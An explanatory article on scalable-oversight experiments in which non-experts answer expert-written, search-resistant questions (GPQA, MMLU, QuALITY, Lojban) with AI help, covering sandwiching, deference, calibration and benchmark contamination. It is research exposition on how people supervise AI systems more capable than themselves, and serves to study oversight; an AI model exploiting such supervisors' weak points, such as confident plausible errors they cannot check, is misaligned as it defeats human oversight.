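# Non-experts answering expert-written, search-resistant questions with AI assistance

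## Why researchers test people on questions they cannot check

Since 2022, several research groups have run experiments in which people use a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to help them answer hard questions from fields they never studied. Specialists wrote most of the questions. Many are *search-resistant*, meaning a capable outsider usually gets them wrong even with plenty of time and free use of the web. The participants are *non-experts* only in the sense that they lack training in the question's field, so a physicist counts as one when the question is about viruses. Much of this work belongs to the study of *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

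A participant with a history degree might be given a graduate-level organic chemistry question with four possible answers, like those in GPQA, a test set designed to be hard for non-experts even with web access. The model answers C and supports it with a named reaction mechanism and four steps of reasoning, but the explanation would read much the same if C were wrong. She can ask for the reasoning again, restart the conversation to see whether the answer changes, or look up the technical terms. These checks give her some evidence, since a model that switches between C and A is plainly unreliable on the question. But a model that has learned something false may answer C every time, and a web page that confirms what a term means doesn't establish whether the term applies here. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because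 the participants knew too little about the subject to object.

### The hidden answer key

The experimenter knows that the answer is B. Without an answer key, nobody could score the historian, and the study would measure only how persuasive the model is. The historian must not see the key, because the study is about what she does when she cannot check the answer. While she works, she is in a similar position to someone supervising a more capable system. She has tools and an adviser that may be unreliable, but no direct way to confirm a decision. Her mistakes, however, are found as soon as someone scores her answers, and they harm nobody. Bowman and colleagues give this as a reason for the design.

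Researchers have to work to keep the answers hidden from participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the researchers who dealt with participants had no access to the answers either, except for two tests that were already public. A few participants found questions from those two tests posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data early on one test and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. Answers can also leak to the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) reused public question sets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and acknowledge that their model may have seen the questions in training, in which case the results would overstate how well it can answer new ones.

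Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each of their answers, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They acknowledge that participants therefore never had to decide without such feedback when a method was reliable enough to use, as a real supervisor must.

### Sandwiching

Several of these studies use a design called *sandwiching*. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2021 with GPT-3, an early large language model, in mind. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of medical text, both sound and unsound, and by default the model continued whatever kind of text a prompt resembled. The problem was how people who knew less medicine than the model could get the best advice out of it, and how they would know that they had.

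Cotra suggested practicing on cases where somebody does know the answer. The researcher picks a task where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Without consulting the more capable group, the less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could have. In one of her examples, people who cannot code try to train a coding model as well as expert programmers do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell anticipated the idea.

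Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles: non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The model probably has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it when simply asked. In each round, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. Researchers repeat these rounds with better methods. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people could trust it on tasks for which no expert exists.

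Bowman and colleagues simplified the full protocol in two ways for their own experiment. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it. They also replaced live experts with stored labels, the answers that came with an existing question set. They argue that success with a fixed model is nearly as good evidence as success under the full protocol, which seems fair. Failure is harder to interpret, because retraining might have worked where conversation did not. Using stored labels is the more serious limitation, because researchers can then check whether an answer is right but not how much an expert could have got out of the same model. It also confines the experiment to questions with one undisputed answer, whereas Cotra had mostly wanted "fuzzy" tasks such as giving advice. Recchia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues nonetheless kept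 both simplifications, presumably in large part because of cost.

### The five comparisons

A score for people with AI help means little without other groups' scores to compare it with. The table gives hypothetical results for each group on 100 four-option questions, along with the reason for including that group.

| Who answers | Correct out of 100 | What stays unknown without this group |
|---|---|---|
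| Person alone | 30 | Whether the questions are really beyond the participants |
| Person with web search | 36 | Whether a gain comes from the AI or from having anything at all to consult |
| AI alone | 60 | Whether the person improves on the AI or spoils its answers |
| Person with AI | 57 | The effect of the help itself |
| Expert | 80 | How far the assisted answers fall short of what training can achieve |

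The third row shows that participants would have scored three points more by copying the AI's answers. A study that left out the AI-alone group would have missed this and reported that the AI was a great help. For questions about oversight, this is the most damaging omission, because a supervisor is not supposed to copy the AI. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether any oversight method beats simply deferring to the model. *Complementarity*, when person and AI together do better than either alone, would require a score above 60 here.

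Few studies have all five groups. Bowman and colleagues barred their unassisted participants from the web and took their expert figures from published estimates. Zhang and colleagues tested people with web access only, people with AI, the AI alone and, on four of their eight tests, experts. Those experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, whereas the novices had ample time. "Better than experts" in such a study means better than experts under time pressure, who might score higher with more time.

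### Measures of accuracy and reliance

*Accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly, 57% for the assisted group above. It depends on how researchers score and combine answers. Recchia and colleagues asked for probabilities and counted a question as correct only if the participant assigned the right answer a probability above 50%, so an answer of exactly 50% earned no credit. Xu and colleagues report accuracy both for individuals and for the majority vote of several people on each item, which was about six percentage points higher.

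*Uplift* is the gain in accuracy that AI access brings compared with people without AI. The baseline has to be stated because, in the table, uplift is 27 percentage points over people working alone and 21 over people with the web. Zhang and colleagues use the stricter web baseline. The unit also has to be stated, since a rise from 36% to 57% is 21 percentage points, a factor of about 1.6 in accuracy, or a factor of about 2.4 in the odds of a correct answer.

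*Deference* means adopting the AI's answer as one's own, and *override* means rejecting it for another. Suppose that the assisted participant defers on 85 of the 100 questions, and the AI is right on 54 of these and wrong on 31. She overrides it on the other 15, rejecting six correct answers and nine wrong ones. She picks the right option in only three of those nine cases, because each question has four options and two of the remaining three are also wrong. Her score is therefore 54 plus 3, or 57, while the AI alone scores 60. She defers 90% of the time when the AI is right and about 78% of the time when it is wrong, so she has some sense of when to doubt it, but not enough to improve on its score.

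Total accuracy doesn't show any of this, so Xu and colleagues report gains separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. A final answer that matches the AI's doesn't prove that the participant deferred to it, since they may have already known the answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore record each participant's probabilities before and after the conversation with the AI.

### Measures of confidence

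*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If the historian says "80% sure" on 50 questions and gets 40 right, she is calibrated at that level. If she gets 30 right, she is overconfident by 20 points. Bowman and colleagues sort answers into five bins, centered on confidence levels from 25% to 100%, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, if 39% of the answers in the 42% bin are correct, the gap is 3 points. As they describe it, the average is taken over bins, so a nearly empty bin can count as much as a full one.

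*Discrimination* is the ability to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a participant gives three correct answers with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. This fraction, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A value of 1 means that confidence separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. Xu and colleagues found values near 0.50 for their model's confidence on questions about deception.

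A person can be well calibrated even if her confidence is no higher on the answers she gets right than on those she gets wrong. For example, if she says "57%" on every question and gets 57% right, she is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use her confidence to choose which answers to check.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. An answer given at 90% has a squared gap of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The person who always says 57% gets about 0.25. Someone equally accurate who says 80% whenever she is right and 40% whenever she is wrong gets about 0.09, although her calibration is poor (she is always right at 80% and never right at 40%). The score therefore mixes calibration with discrimination, so it helps to look at each separately as well. Xu and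 colleagues used the Brier score to choose among ways of obtaining a confidence figure from their model. Asking the model directly and then rescaling its replies scored best, at 0.174.

### What 70% means on different kinds of question

Someone who knows nothing still scores 50% on average on two-option questions and 20% on five-option ones, according to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring rules by Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023). With four options, the average is 25%. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers with two options and 60% with four. The old correction for guessing, which subtracts 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, gives the same results. On a 100-question test, 70 right and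 30 wrong answers earn 40 points with two options and 60 with four.

Select-all-that-apply questions are hard to answer correctly by guessing. Zhang and colleagues used questions with 4 to 10 statements each, and an answer counts as correct only if the person marks every true statement and no false ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would succeed on average once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The figures below for this format assume that errors on different statements are independent.

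| Format | Score from pure guessing | What lies behind a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | Knows 40% of the answers |
| Four options | 25% | Knows 60% of the answers |
| Select all, 4 statements | 6% | Judges about 91% of single statements correctly |
| Select all, 10 statements | 0.1% | Judges about 96% of single statements correctly |

The guessing model fits AI-assisted people only loosely. Kanzow and colleagues point out that most examinees have partial knowledge that informs their guesses. A participant using a persuasive AI model may also be misinformed. If she follows its wrong answer on a two-option question, she scores zero, whereas random guessing would average 50%. The formula does not account for such below-chance scores.

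People can likewise score low on select-all questions despite knowing a fair amount. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave non-experts such questions on everyday and professional texts, without AI help. Only 17.9% of their answers matched the key exactly, yet 60.6% of the options they ticked were correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore also count how many ticks one would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied 41 scoring methods to existing examination answers, and mean scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.98 depending on the method.

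## Out-of-field PhDs with web search: the GPQA benchmark

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues introduced in November 2023. Participants had no AI assistance, so the study measured how well skilled people answer questions outside their own field using only the web. That result is the baseline for judging whether AI assistance helps people answer such questions.

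### Building and testing the questions

Specialists wrote each question in their own field, and other specialists in that field answered it. Highly skilled people from other fields tried the same questions with unrestricted access to the web.

The design needs both experts and non-experts, because a low score among non-experts would prove little without a higher score among experts. Non-experts may miss a question because it requires specialist knowledge, but also because it is ambiguous or its author got the answer wrong. If experts reach the author's answer and non-experts do not, ambiguity or author error becomes a much less likely explanation.

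Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) report the GPQA results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* as background to their work on spotting errors in models' reasoning. The non-experts got 34% right, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question. The experts got 65%, or 74% excluding errors they later recognized. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39%. The table also gives each score corrected for guessing.

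| Who answered | Correct | Share of answers known, if the rest were blind guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web search | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 at GPQA's release | 39% | 19% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, leaving out recognized errors | 74% | 65% |

By this estimate, the non-experts worked out about one answer in eight. The true share may be somewhat higher, because well-written wrong options can pull scores below chance. Either way, the share is low for half an hour of searching, and given the time spent, laziness is an unlikely explanation.

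Sources disagree about what the 74% leaves out. Steel.dev, a software vendor that keeps a registry of AI tests, refers to "identified mistakes", which could mean mistakes that experts recognized as their own. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead describe an adjustment for flawed questions. Some of the remaining disagreements between experts and the answer key may well result from errors in the key.

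### What searching fails to supply

Even with web access, the non-experts scored far below the experts, but the scores don't show why. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, describes the questions as requiring understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search. This is a fair account of what the question writers were aiming for, but it is not a finding about what the non-experts searched for or where they went wrong. The explanations that follow are therefore conjecture.

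Here is an invented question. A chemist cools 2-methylcyclohexanone to −78 °C, adds LDA, a strong and bulky base, and then adds methyl iodide. How many different kinds of carbon atom does the main product have: 5, 6, 7 or 8? The starting material is a ring of six carbon atoms. One of them carries an oxygen atom, and one of its two neighbors carries a methyl group (a single carbon with its hydrogens). The reaction adds a second methyl group next to the oxygen-bearing carbon. In the cold, a bulky base removes a hydrogen from the less crowded side, the one without a methyl group, so the new group attaches there. This makes the product symmetrical, so its eight carbon atoms are of five kinds.

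A chemist sees that the answer depends on which side reacts. An outsider sees a list of reagents and doesn't know there is a choice to make, so he searches for the names of the chemicals. Searching for the name of the rule he needs, kinetic versus thermodynamic control, would help him a lot, but that name isn't in the question.

Suppose he does find a page about adding methyl groups to this sort of compound. It may describe the reaction with a weaker base at a higher temperature, conditions under which the more crowded side tends to react and the product has seven kinds of carbon atom. The page would be accurate and might show the same starting material, but it would lead him to the wrong option. He could reject it only if he already knew that the base and temperature matter.

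Even the right page shows him only which side reacts. He still has to draw the product and use symmetry to count its carbon atoms, which he must learn to do somewhere else. The chance of error grows with each step, so someone who gets each of three independent steps right 80% of the time gets all three right only about half the time.

Researchers could separate these difficulties by giving one group of non-experts the name of the relevant concept, another the right page, and a third the question broken into steps, then comparing the gains. The experiment would be worth doing because a language model can provide all this help at once, by naming the rule, skipping the misleading page and doing the counting.

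### The Diamond subset

Tests of language models often use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI, a question is included if the experts who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. This filter is sensible for testing models because it removes doubtful questions as well as easy ones. However, the non-experts' scores on Diamond are not a sound measure of its difficulty, because their answers helped determine which questions were included. Their average on the subset cannot exceed one third, regardless of how hard the questions are.

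The effect can be large even if the filter doesn't select harder questions. Suppose each non-expert has a 34% chance of answering any question in the pool correctly. All three then fail with probability 0.66³, or 0.29, and exactly one succeeds with probability 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or 0.44, so about 73% of the questions pass this part of the filter. On those, the average number of correct answers is 0.44/0.73, or roughly 0.61 out of three, a score of 20%. But these questions are no harder than the rest, so three new people with the same skills would average 34% on them.

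Real questions vary in difficulty, so the filter also selects some that are harder for everyone. The table gives expected scores for three hypothetical pools, each averaging 34% before filtering.

| A non-expert's chance of being right | Original non-experts on the questions kept | New non-experts on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 34% on every question | 20% | 34% |
| 25% on three quarters of them, 61% on the rest | 18% | 29% |
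| 20% on four fifths of them, 90% on the rest | 14% | 21% |

The newcomers do better in every row, and they would for any mix of difficulties unless every question was either hopeless or certain for everybody. This is because, at any given difficulty, discarding the cases in which two or three people happened to succeed lowers the average of the cases that remain. How much better the newcomers would do on the real Diamond set depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty, which can't be determined from the headline figures.

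The filter raised the experts' scores on Diamond because it kept questions that they had answered correctly. New experts should therefore do somewhat worse on Diamond than the original ones did. Since the filter also lowered the non-experts' scores, the subset exaggerates the gap between the two groups. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list kept by a firm that compares AI models, mistakenly gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as scores on Diamond. Those figures are for the wider set, and 34% is slightly above the highest score the original non-experts could have had on Diamond under the filter.

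Anyone who tests AI-assisted people on Diamond therefore also needs a new web-only group. If every question were equally hard, an assisted group that scored 50% would appear to have gained 30 points over the original non-experts, but its gain over comparable newcomers would be only 16. Lay people's later scores on Diamond are a loose check on the prediction at best, because these people had less training than GPQA's non-experts.

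### How search resistance wears off

Whether a question resists searching depends on who searches, how long they spend, and what is on the web at the time. GPQA's non-experts searched the web in 2023. Anyone can now download the questions from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, or as a password-protected file, according to Steel.dev. The password presumably keeps automated crawlers away from the text, but it doesn't stop a person from posting a question and its answer in a forum or a paper's appendix. A non-expert could then find the answer by searching for the question's wording.

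*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives an idea of how often this might work. It took 513 questions from MMLU, an older collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and searched the web for the first 150 characters of each. For 25.3% of them, the correct answer appeared in the top five results. Some of these matches must be accidental, because a short answer can appear on an unrelated page. A stricter test also required the results to reproduce more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met it. That is probably a better estimate of how many had leaked, although it misses paraphrases.

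The MMLU figure does not apply to GPQA. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found leaked test items in all six multiple-choice benchmarks it examined, but the share of leaked items ranged from 1% to 47%. AI systems that search the web can also encounter leaked items. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that look up relevant knowledge from those that retrieve the exact test question and its answer key, and warns that even specialized search tools are vulnerable when they cover a benchmark's source material. People can also find test questions and their answers by searching manually, as a few participants in Zhang and colleagues' biology study did.

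The second threat is that search engines now return answers written by language models. It is newer and probably more serious, because it doesn't require anyone to have posted the question. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models, was available in the company's AI search mode. A participant told to use only the web can paste a question into that mode and receive a reasoned answer, perhaps without thinking of it as help from an AI.

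Even occasional use of AI answers by the web-only group can make a study substantially underestimate how much AI assistance helps. Suppose that people in this group would score 34% without AI, but on one question in five they adopt an AI answer that is right 95% of the time. Their score rises by a fifth of the 61-point difference, to about 46%, so any uplift measured against them is 12 points too small.

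Experimenters who want a true web-only group therefore have to block these answers, since asking participants to ignore them is unlikely to be enough. They could turn off or filter the search engine's AI features, block chatbot sites and record which pages participants visit. Model-written text published on ordinary web pages would still get through. Using a frozen copy of the web from before 2023 would avoid most of this problem, but it would be clumsier to search and would lack recent research. Experimenters also can't reuse the old figure of 34%, because the web has changed since those participants searched it.

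### Models above the experts

When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39%, between the non-experts' 34% and the experts' 65%, as sandwiching requires. Its score seemed to leave plenty of room for later models to improve. Belshaw, in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, repeated the claim that the questions would be useful for studying how to supervise future models "significantly more capable" than the best public ones.

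That room had gone by September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% on Diamond for the model of that name. The other five models in the same table, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the model's best result across effort settings. The ranking also means little, because a score of 96% leaves about eight wrong answers out of 198, and the statistical uncertainty on a test of this size is nearly three points either way.

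Newer models have since appeared. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of its general index, with Gemini 4 Neon third. But interest in GPQA has faded. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPQA is not among them. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* highlights other science tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations". In any case, a rise from 96% to 98% would mean only four more correct answers, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those questions.

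A model's score on Diamond is not strictly comparable with the experts' score on the wider set. Experts should find Diamond easier, because the filter removed questions that experts had answered wrongly. Steel.dev lists an expert score of about 69%, which would still leave the models far ahead. If that figure is roughly right, sandwiching no longer works with these models and questions, because a participant can outscore the experts by copying every answer, without supervising the model.

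Experts also can't reliably judge the answers of a model that is more accurate than they are. If an expert is right on 70% of the questions and the model on 96%, and their errors are independent, then only the model is right on 0.96 × 0.30, or 28.8%, of the questions, and only the expert is right on 0.04 × 0.70, or 2.8%. When they disagree and one of them is right, the model is right about ten times out of eleven. An expert who corrected the model wherever they disagreed would therefore make its answers less accurate.

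Researchers can still use the answer key to score participants, because the question writers had an answer in mind for each question and never had to find it among four options. In that respect, the situation is closer to the one scalable oversight is meant for. But the AI now makes too few errors to study. A perfect supervisor could score at most four percentage points higher than someone who copied the AI's answers, and a participant who answered 20 questions would see fewer than one wrong AI answer on average, too few to show much about whether people notice such errors. Researchers can give participants a weaker model that makes more errors, but they are then studying the supervision of a system less capable than those already in use. They can also write harder questions, but these will need the same costly testing on experts and outsiders, and AI will presumably come to answer nearly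 all of them correctly too.

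## Chatting with an unreliable assistant: the 2022 exam-question experiment

GPQA's non-experts had only the web to help them. A year earlier, in the first test of the sandwiching design, Bowman and colleagues had given people an AI assistant instead. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which its developers had trained on human feedback to give helpful replies. It got 57% of MMLU exam questions right when asked directly, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o, itself now an old model, scores 84% according to a ranking cited in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The 2022 accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, but how people handled a fallible one may be of more lasting interest.

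### Two tasks and ten participants

The MMLU questions come mostly from practice tests for high-school, college and professional exams. In one, a land deed limits future buyers to large lots with single-family homes, and the test-taker must classify this restriction as an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant, which most people lack the vocabulary to do.

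The other task used QuALITY, a set of four-option questions about passages of around 5,000 words, many of them short stories. A passage takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they lacked time rather than knowledge. Skimming for a keyword is seldom enough to answer a question. In the paper that introduced the set, *QuALITY* (2021), readers judged that answering 81% of the harder questions and 74% of the easier ones required at least a long paragraph or two of the passage.

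Surge AI, a data-labeling company, supplied five participants for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Any benefit from practice would therefore have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful. But participants showed little sign of learning. Although they saw the correct answer after each question, their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the aided questions.

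Participants could chat with the assistant however they liked. The software loaded the QuALITY passages into the conversation, but participants had to ask the question themselves. A reset button let them restart with an assistant that had no record of its earlier replies. The instructions warned that anyone who simply asked for the answer would get less than three quarters of the questions right, and invited participants to aim for 80% or 90%.

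Bowman and colleagues banned web search in the unaided condition but state no such rule for the aided one. They mention that participants had limited means of fact-checking the model, which suggests that web search played little part. If some participants did use it, some of the performance attributed to the assistant came from web search.

### Accuracy

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
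|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the "best method", the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and an automatic scorer picked which version to base the answer on. People with the model beat this method by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. They also beat unaided people by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY.

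Bowman and colleagues report gains of "up to 36 points" over unaided performance. That figure comes from pooled votes on QuALITY, which were 86% accurate with assistance and 50% without. The same comparison on MMLU gives a gain of only 12 points, because pooling there helped the unaided group much more than the aided one.

The aided participants' lead over the model is less certain than it looks in the table. The model answered every question in each validation set (a portion set aside for development), while the participants answered a random 100. This sampling gives the participants' average a standard error of two to four points, depending on how often they tended to miss the same questions. A measured lead of 10 points is probably real, but the true lead could easily be 5 or 15.

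The expert figures are also rough. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, estimated expert performance from the scores of top exam candidates where these were available and from educated guesses elsewhere. The QuALITY "experts" were people who answered without the time limit.

### How participants questioned the assistant

On MMLU, participants came to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before they mentioned the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early. Some presented each option as a separate true-or-false claim and reset the conversation between claims. The participant with the land-deed question asked what each of the four terms meant and which one fitted, then reset the conversation and pasted in the whole scenario. Both times, the assistant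 correctly chose "negative covenant".

The same approach failed on a question about a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White, which asked what style of leadership got the most work out of participants. In separate conversations, the assistant rejected both the laissez-faire and the authoritarian style, so the participant chose "democratic". The correct answer was "authoritarian". Resetting exposed no contradiction on that point because the assistant made the same mistake each time. One clue was that one reply named democratic leadership as the most productive, while another ranked a "participative" style above it.

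On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant's answers against the story, which was a better test than consistency. They asked the assistant to quote the part of the story that contained the answer, then searched the text to see whether the quotation was real and what surrounded it. Even a paraphrase often contained a name or an object they could search for. This worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was, where the assistant made things up more often.

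### Confidence

The assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, in both cases by more than it raised their accuracy. This helped on QuALITY, where participants had been about 11 points underconfident without the assistant and were within two points of their actual accuracy with it. On MMLU, they went from about three points underconfident to about five points overconfident. Calibration error fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

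The pooled answers are more concerning. On MMLU, the vote of the four aided participants reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. These answers included about 16 of the 22 errors. On QuALITY, 88% of the 89 most confident answers were correct, but they included about 11 of the 14 errors. Rechecking only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors on both tests.

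The voting method helps to explain this. Bowman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. If all four choose B with only 60% confidence, B comes out at more than 99%. This would be reasonable if the four had reached B independently. But they had all consulted the same model, and if it had given each of them the same false information, their agreement was little more evidence for B than one person's opinion.

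### The two excluded participants

All these figures for people come from four participants per task. The fifth participant in each task had done far better than the others without the assistant, scoring 84% against their average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues left these two out because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

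The reason is fair, but the exclusion removes the people with the least to gain. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Even if both had scored 100% with the assistant, the average gain would have dropped from 18.2 to 17.8 points on MMLU and from 28.2 to 24.8 on QuALITY. If the assistant had made no difference to them, the gains would have been 14.6 and 22.6 points. There is still a benefit in either case, but the reported gains are for people selected for doing poorly alone. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

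The lead over the model would probably have grown if the two had stayed in, but the larger lead would have been misleading because they could beat the model without its help.

### How searchable the exam questions are

MMLU is far from search-resistant. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* later found 24.3% of the test questions together with their answers on pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If the same share held for the questions in this experiment, and those questions were no easier than the rest, a participant who found every posted answer would have gone from 57% to about 68% correct without any AI. That increase is more than half of the 18-point gain.

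A search would also have answered many of the other questions. The four legal terms in the land-deed question have textbook definitions, and the participant used the assistant largely to look them up. Without a web-only group, we cannot tell how much of the gain on MMLU came from the AI.

The questions were also not far beyond the participants. They scored 57% on four-option questions without help, which means they knew about 43% of the answers after correcting for guessing. The corresponding figure for GPQA's non-experts, who had the web, was 12%. Other lay people found MMLU harder. Crowd workers scored only 34.5% in the original MMLU paper, so effort and selection evidently matter a good deal.

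### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

Participants who already know 43% of the answers can do well with an AI without judging its claims. Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this in the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. In unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the gap was wider, with 3.6 messages on questions they got right and 5.8 on questions they got wrong. In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy in the original data was highest when participants sent no messages.

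They suggest that participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, for a total of 55. The AI gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she defers to it only on the questions she doesn't know, she gets her own 40 right plus 36 of the other 60, or 76. That is 21 points above her own score and 16 above the AI's, but she has still accepted all 24 of the AI's wrong answers on the questions she didn't know.

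If participants knew 43% of the MMLU answers and the model was right on 57% of the rest, this rule predicts a score of 75.6%. They scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on the questions that people didn't know. If it got only half of those right, the rule would predict about 71%, and skillful questioning would have to explain the remaining four points or so.

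The message counts are weaker evidence. Hard questions presumably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that talking longer did harm. The participants might have done even worse on those questions if they had stopped sooner. Recording what they believed before each conversation would have helped settle this.

If the rule accounts for most of the gain on MMLU, the result is poor evidence about oversight, because the advantage shrinks as the AI improves. The table continues the example with better AIs and adds a version in which the person is wrong on a tenth of the questions she thinks she knows.

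| AI alone | Rule, if she is always right when sure | Rule, if she is right 90% of the time when sure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 72% |
| 80% | 88% | 84% |
| 95% | 97% | 93% |

With the best AI, she gains almost nothing if her knowledge is perfect, and she makes the results worse if it isn't.

Deferring also works only if the AI gets the question in a form it can answer. In a study by Chang and colleagues, people using GPT-4o to answer MMLU math questions did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, the team examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had been right in all 50 trials when given the full question. GPT-4o gave the participant the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the participant had asked something slightly different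 or left out a necessary detail.

The rule explains the QuALITY result much less well. Participants didn't already know the obscure stories and couldn't read one in five minutes, so they could answer little from their own knowledge. Unaided participants found some answers by skimming, but they don't seem to have known which of their answers were right. Their score of 49% corresponds to finding 31% of the answers and guessing the rest. If they had been certain of the answers they found and reported the minimum confidence of 25% for the others, their average confidence would also have been 49%, but it was 38%. On MMLU, the same calculation gives 57%, close to the 54% that participants reported.

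The transcripts also support this. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, where participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. The gain more likely came from the assistant quickly finding the relevant passage, which the participant could then read. Reading the passage lets participants check the AI's answer, but only if they have a text that contains the evidence and that a layperson can understand.

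## Law, surgery and Lojban questions with an AI that is right three times in four

In the 2022 experiment, participants could compare the assistant's answers with what they already knew or with the text of a story. Recchia and colleagues studied how people do when they have less to check the answers against. Their two experiments used two-option questions that laypeople answer only slightly better than chance, and an AI that answered exactly three quarters of them correctly. Participants in the chat experiment could only talk to the AI, while those in the research experiment read its answer and then searched the web for about 20 minutes.

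### A question about crying at a funeral

One question asks which of two sentences in Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two sentences differ only in one word, which is *klaku* in option A and *krixa* in option B. GPT-4 went through them phrase by phrase and chose A, because *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* means to scream. That is essentially right, since *klaku* means to weep and *krixa* is closer to howling. But a participant who had never heard of Lojban would not have noticed if GPT-4 had swapped the two meanings.

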